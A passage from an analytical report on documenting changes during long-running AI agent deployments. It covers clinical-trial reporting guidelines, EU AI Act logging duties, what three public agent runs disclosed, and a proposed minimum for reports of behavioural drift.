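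Memory states are the hardest part to recreate later, and copies of them usually take up little space. If the shop's memory files total one megabyte, nightly copies for six months need about 180 megabytes. The scaffold should also save a copy immediately before every change.

### Rebuilding a log after the run

When nobody kept a log, an analyst can often reconstruct part of one, as Zhang and Esposito did from their interview agent's code repository. But a commit shows only when someone saved a new prompt, and the agent may not have used it until days later. To find out when the agent started using it, the analyst needs the traces, which are stored records of individual calls. If the operator has not deleted them, traces can also reveal new models, new tools and outages.

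Invoices are less precise. Suppose model B accounts for 2% of the requests on the shop's bill for March. The owner may have switched every request to B on the last day of the month, or tried B on one request in 50 throughout the month. A daily breakdown would show which happened, but no invoice contains the wording of a prompt.

Some information usually can't be recovered later, such as a memory that nobody saved or a prompt that someone overwrote in a web form with no edit history. A provider's unannounced change leaves little evidence unless somebody was testing the model at the time. The owner's reasons for a change may survive in emails, but a recollection months later is poor evidence because by then the owner knows how the run turned out. A log entry written afterwards should therefore name its source and margin of error, such as "from commits, accurate to within three days".

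### Existing rules for trials and high-risk AI

Clinical researchers often have to amend a trial's plan, or protocol, after the trial has begun. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a guideline for the protocols of randomised trials, calls for every version of a protocol to include an audit trail with dates and descriptions of the changes. Researchers should report important amendments to the ethics committee and the trial registry as they occur, and describe them in the final report.

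The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reprints an amendment to a trial protocol that would make a good model for an agent's log. The amendment gives the number and date of the new version and of the one it replaces. The researchers had planned to measure how long patients spent on a ventilator after surgery, but decided instead to count the patients who needed one for more than seven days, and explained that hospitals record this reliably. Anyone comparing the results with the original plan can see that the measure changed and why.

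The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the matching guideline for finished trials, requires authors to report important changes made after the trial started, with reasons. They must also describe the treatment and any other care that patients actually received. An agent study could likewise report both the model requested and the model that actually responded, along with any other changes made during the same period.

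*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020), known as SPIRIT-AI, requires a trial protocol to state the version of the algorithm. The protocol should also state whether earlier studies cited in its support used the same version and, if not, what changed and why. CONSORT-AI, the companion guideline for finished trials, also requires the version. Neither guideline is designed for an agent that accumulates a history, so researchers could name the correct model and still omit the agent's memory, which is the part a claim of drift depends on.

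Some evidence suggests that such guidelines improve reporting. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* cites a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. The statement acknowledges that this does not prove the guideline caused the difference. Endorsing journals may have had stricter editors.

The EU AI Act, which unlike these guidelines is law, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The technical documentation must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, and describe relevant changes the provider has made. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending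 law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The clinical guidelines would cover a months-long agent pilot only if researchers ran it as a randomised clinical trial, for example to test an agent that coaches patients. The AI Act's logging duties would probably not cover agents that run a radio station, run an office shop or raise money for charity, because none of these is a listed high-risk use. The duties probably would cover the job-interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied if a company used it in the EU after they take effect.

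Even then, outsiders might learn little, because the documentation is for the authorities, not the public. Logs have to be kept for only six months, so the operator of a year-long run could lawfully delete the first month's logs before the run was over. The technical documentation covers changes by the provider, so it might not mention that the company using the agent had deleted some of the agent's memories.

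### What three public runs disclosed

The table compares what the operators of the runs discussed earlier have made available.

| Field | Radio stations | Project Vend | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names | Most | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of model changes | Some exact, some approximate | Order only | Yes, by day |
| Prompt text | Part of the opening prompt | Part of the first prompt | Exact prompts withheld |
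| Dates of prompt and tool changes | Mostly missing | Missing | In a file for approved researchers |
| Scaffold changes | Described, without a date | Described, without dates | Partly dated; code closed |
| Memory contents | Excerpts of broadcasts | Excerpts of conversations | 165,000 entries, for approved researchers |
| Messages from people | A few, undated | Excerpts | With names and times, for approved researchers |
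| Changes of audience | Date of the public launch | New sites, undated | Conflicting dates for the chat's closure |
| Reasons for changes | Rarely | In general terms | For some changes |

Of the three runs, the AI Village has by far the best record of changes. For the other two, the most useful additions would be the date the radio stations moved to the new scaffold and the dates of Project Vend's prompt edits.

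### Secrecy, privacy and labour

Companies have reasons to keep parts of a log private. A competitor could copy a good prompt, and a customer who knew a shop's exact discount rules could exploit them. A company can publish the date and type of each change immediately, along with a checksum of the wording. When it releases the wording later, readers can use the checksum to verify that the company has not altered it.

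However, an ordinary checksum may reveal a short secret. If outsiders know that the prompt says "never give more than X% off", they can compute the checksum with every number from 1 to 100 in place of X and see which one matches. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the checksum, and publishing the string with the text later.

But a checksum doesn't let anyone test what the prompt does. An outside researcher needs the wording to remove a line and measure the effect. For disputed claims, the company could give the text to an independent researcher under a confidentiality agreement, as AI Digest may do with the Village's raw logs.

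Private data is a harder problem, because memories can contain customers' addresses, complaints and health details. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal information. Most readers don't need to see the memories, but they do need to know whether the operator saved them and when anyone edited them. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the owner may also have to remove it from the saved copies. The log can record the deletion without repeating what was deleted. A later replay from that copy will differ slightly from the original run, and the researcher should say so.

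Keeping a change log takes a small operator little time. If the shop's owner made a change every five days for 60 days and spent ten minutes on each entry, the log would take about two hours. A large provider may have many experiments running at once. During the Claude Code bug, an unrelated experiment hid the fault in most command-line sessions. Nobody could describe each experiment by hand for every affected user, but the software could attach a list of active experiments to each request so that engineers could sort complaints by experiment.

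### A minimum for reports of drift

The following list is a proposal made here, not an existing standard. Anyone who publishes a claim that an agent drifted should state:

1. The first and last day of the run, and the days on which the behaviour changed.
2. The models requested and the models that answered, with dates and the service used.
3. Every known change to the prompt, settings, tools, scaffold or memory rules, with its date and whether the agent's behaviour prompted it. The list should start early enough to include any change whose effects could still be present in the memory.
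4. Memory edits, resets, outages, unusual messages from people and changes of audience.
5. How the authors measured the behaviour, and whether the judge, the choice of transcripts or the logging software changed.
6. Whether anyone ran the same configuration with a different memory, and how many copies they used.
7. Which of these details are missing, which the authors rebuilt afterwards, and whether the prompts and saved memories still exist.

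Authors who cannot supply the second and third items should call the change apparent drift. The same applies if nobody made the comparison in the sixth item, unless other evidence rules out causes other than the agent's history.

A news article doesn't have room for all this, but two sentences would prevent the worst misunderstandings. For the shop, a reporter could write: "Excess discounts tripled on 31 March, the day the owner replaced the agent's model. Nobody has tested whether the new model would have given those discounts without the old agent's notes."
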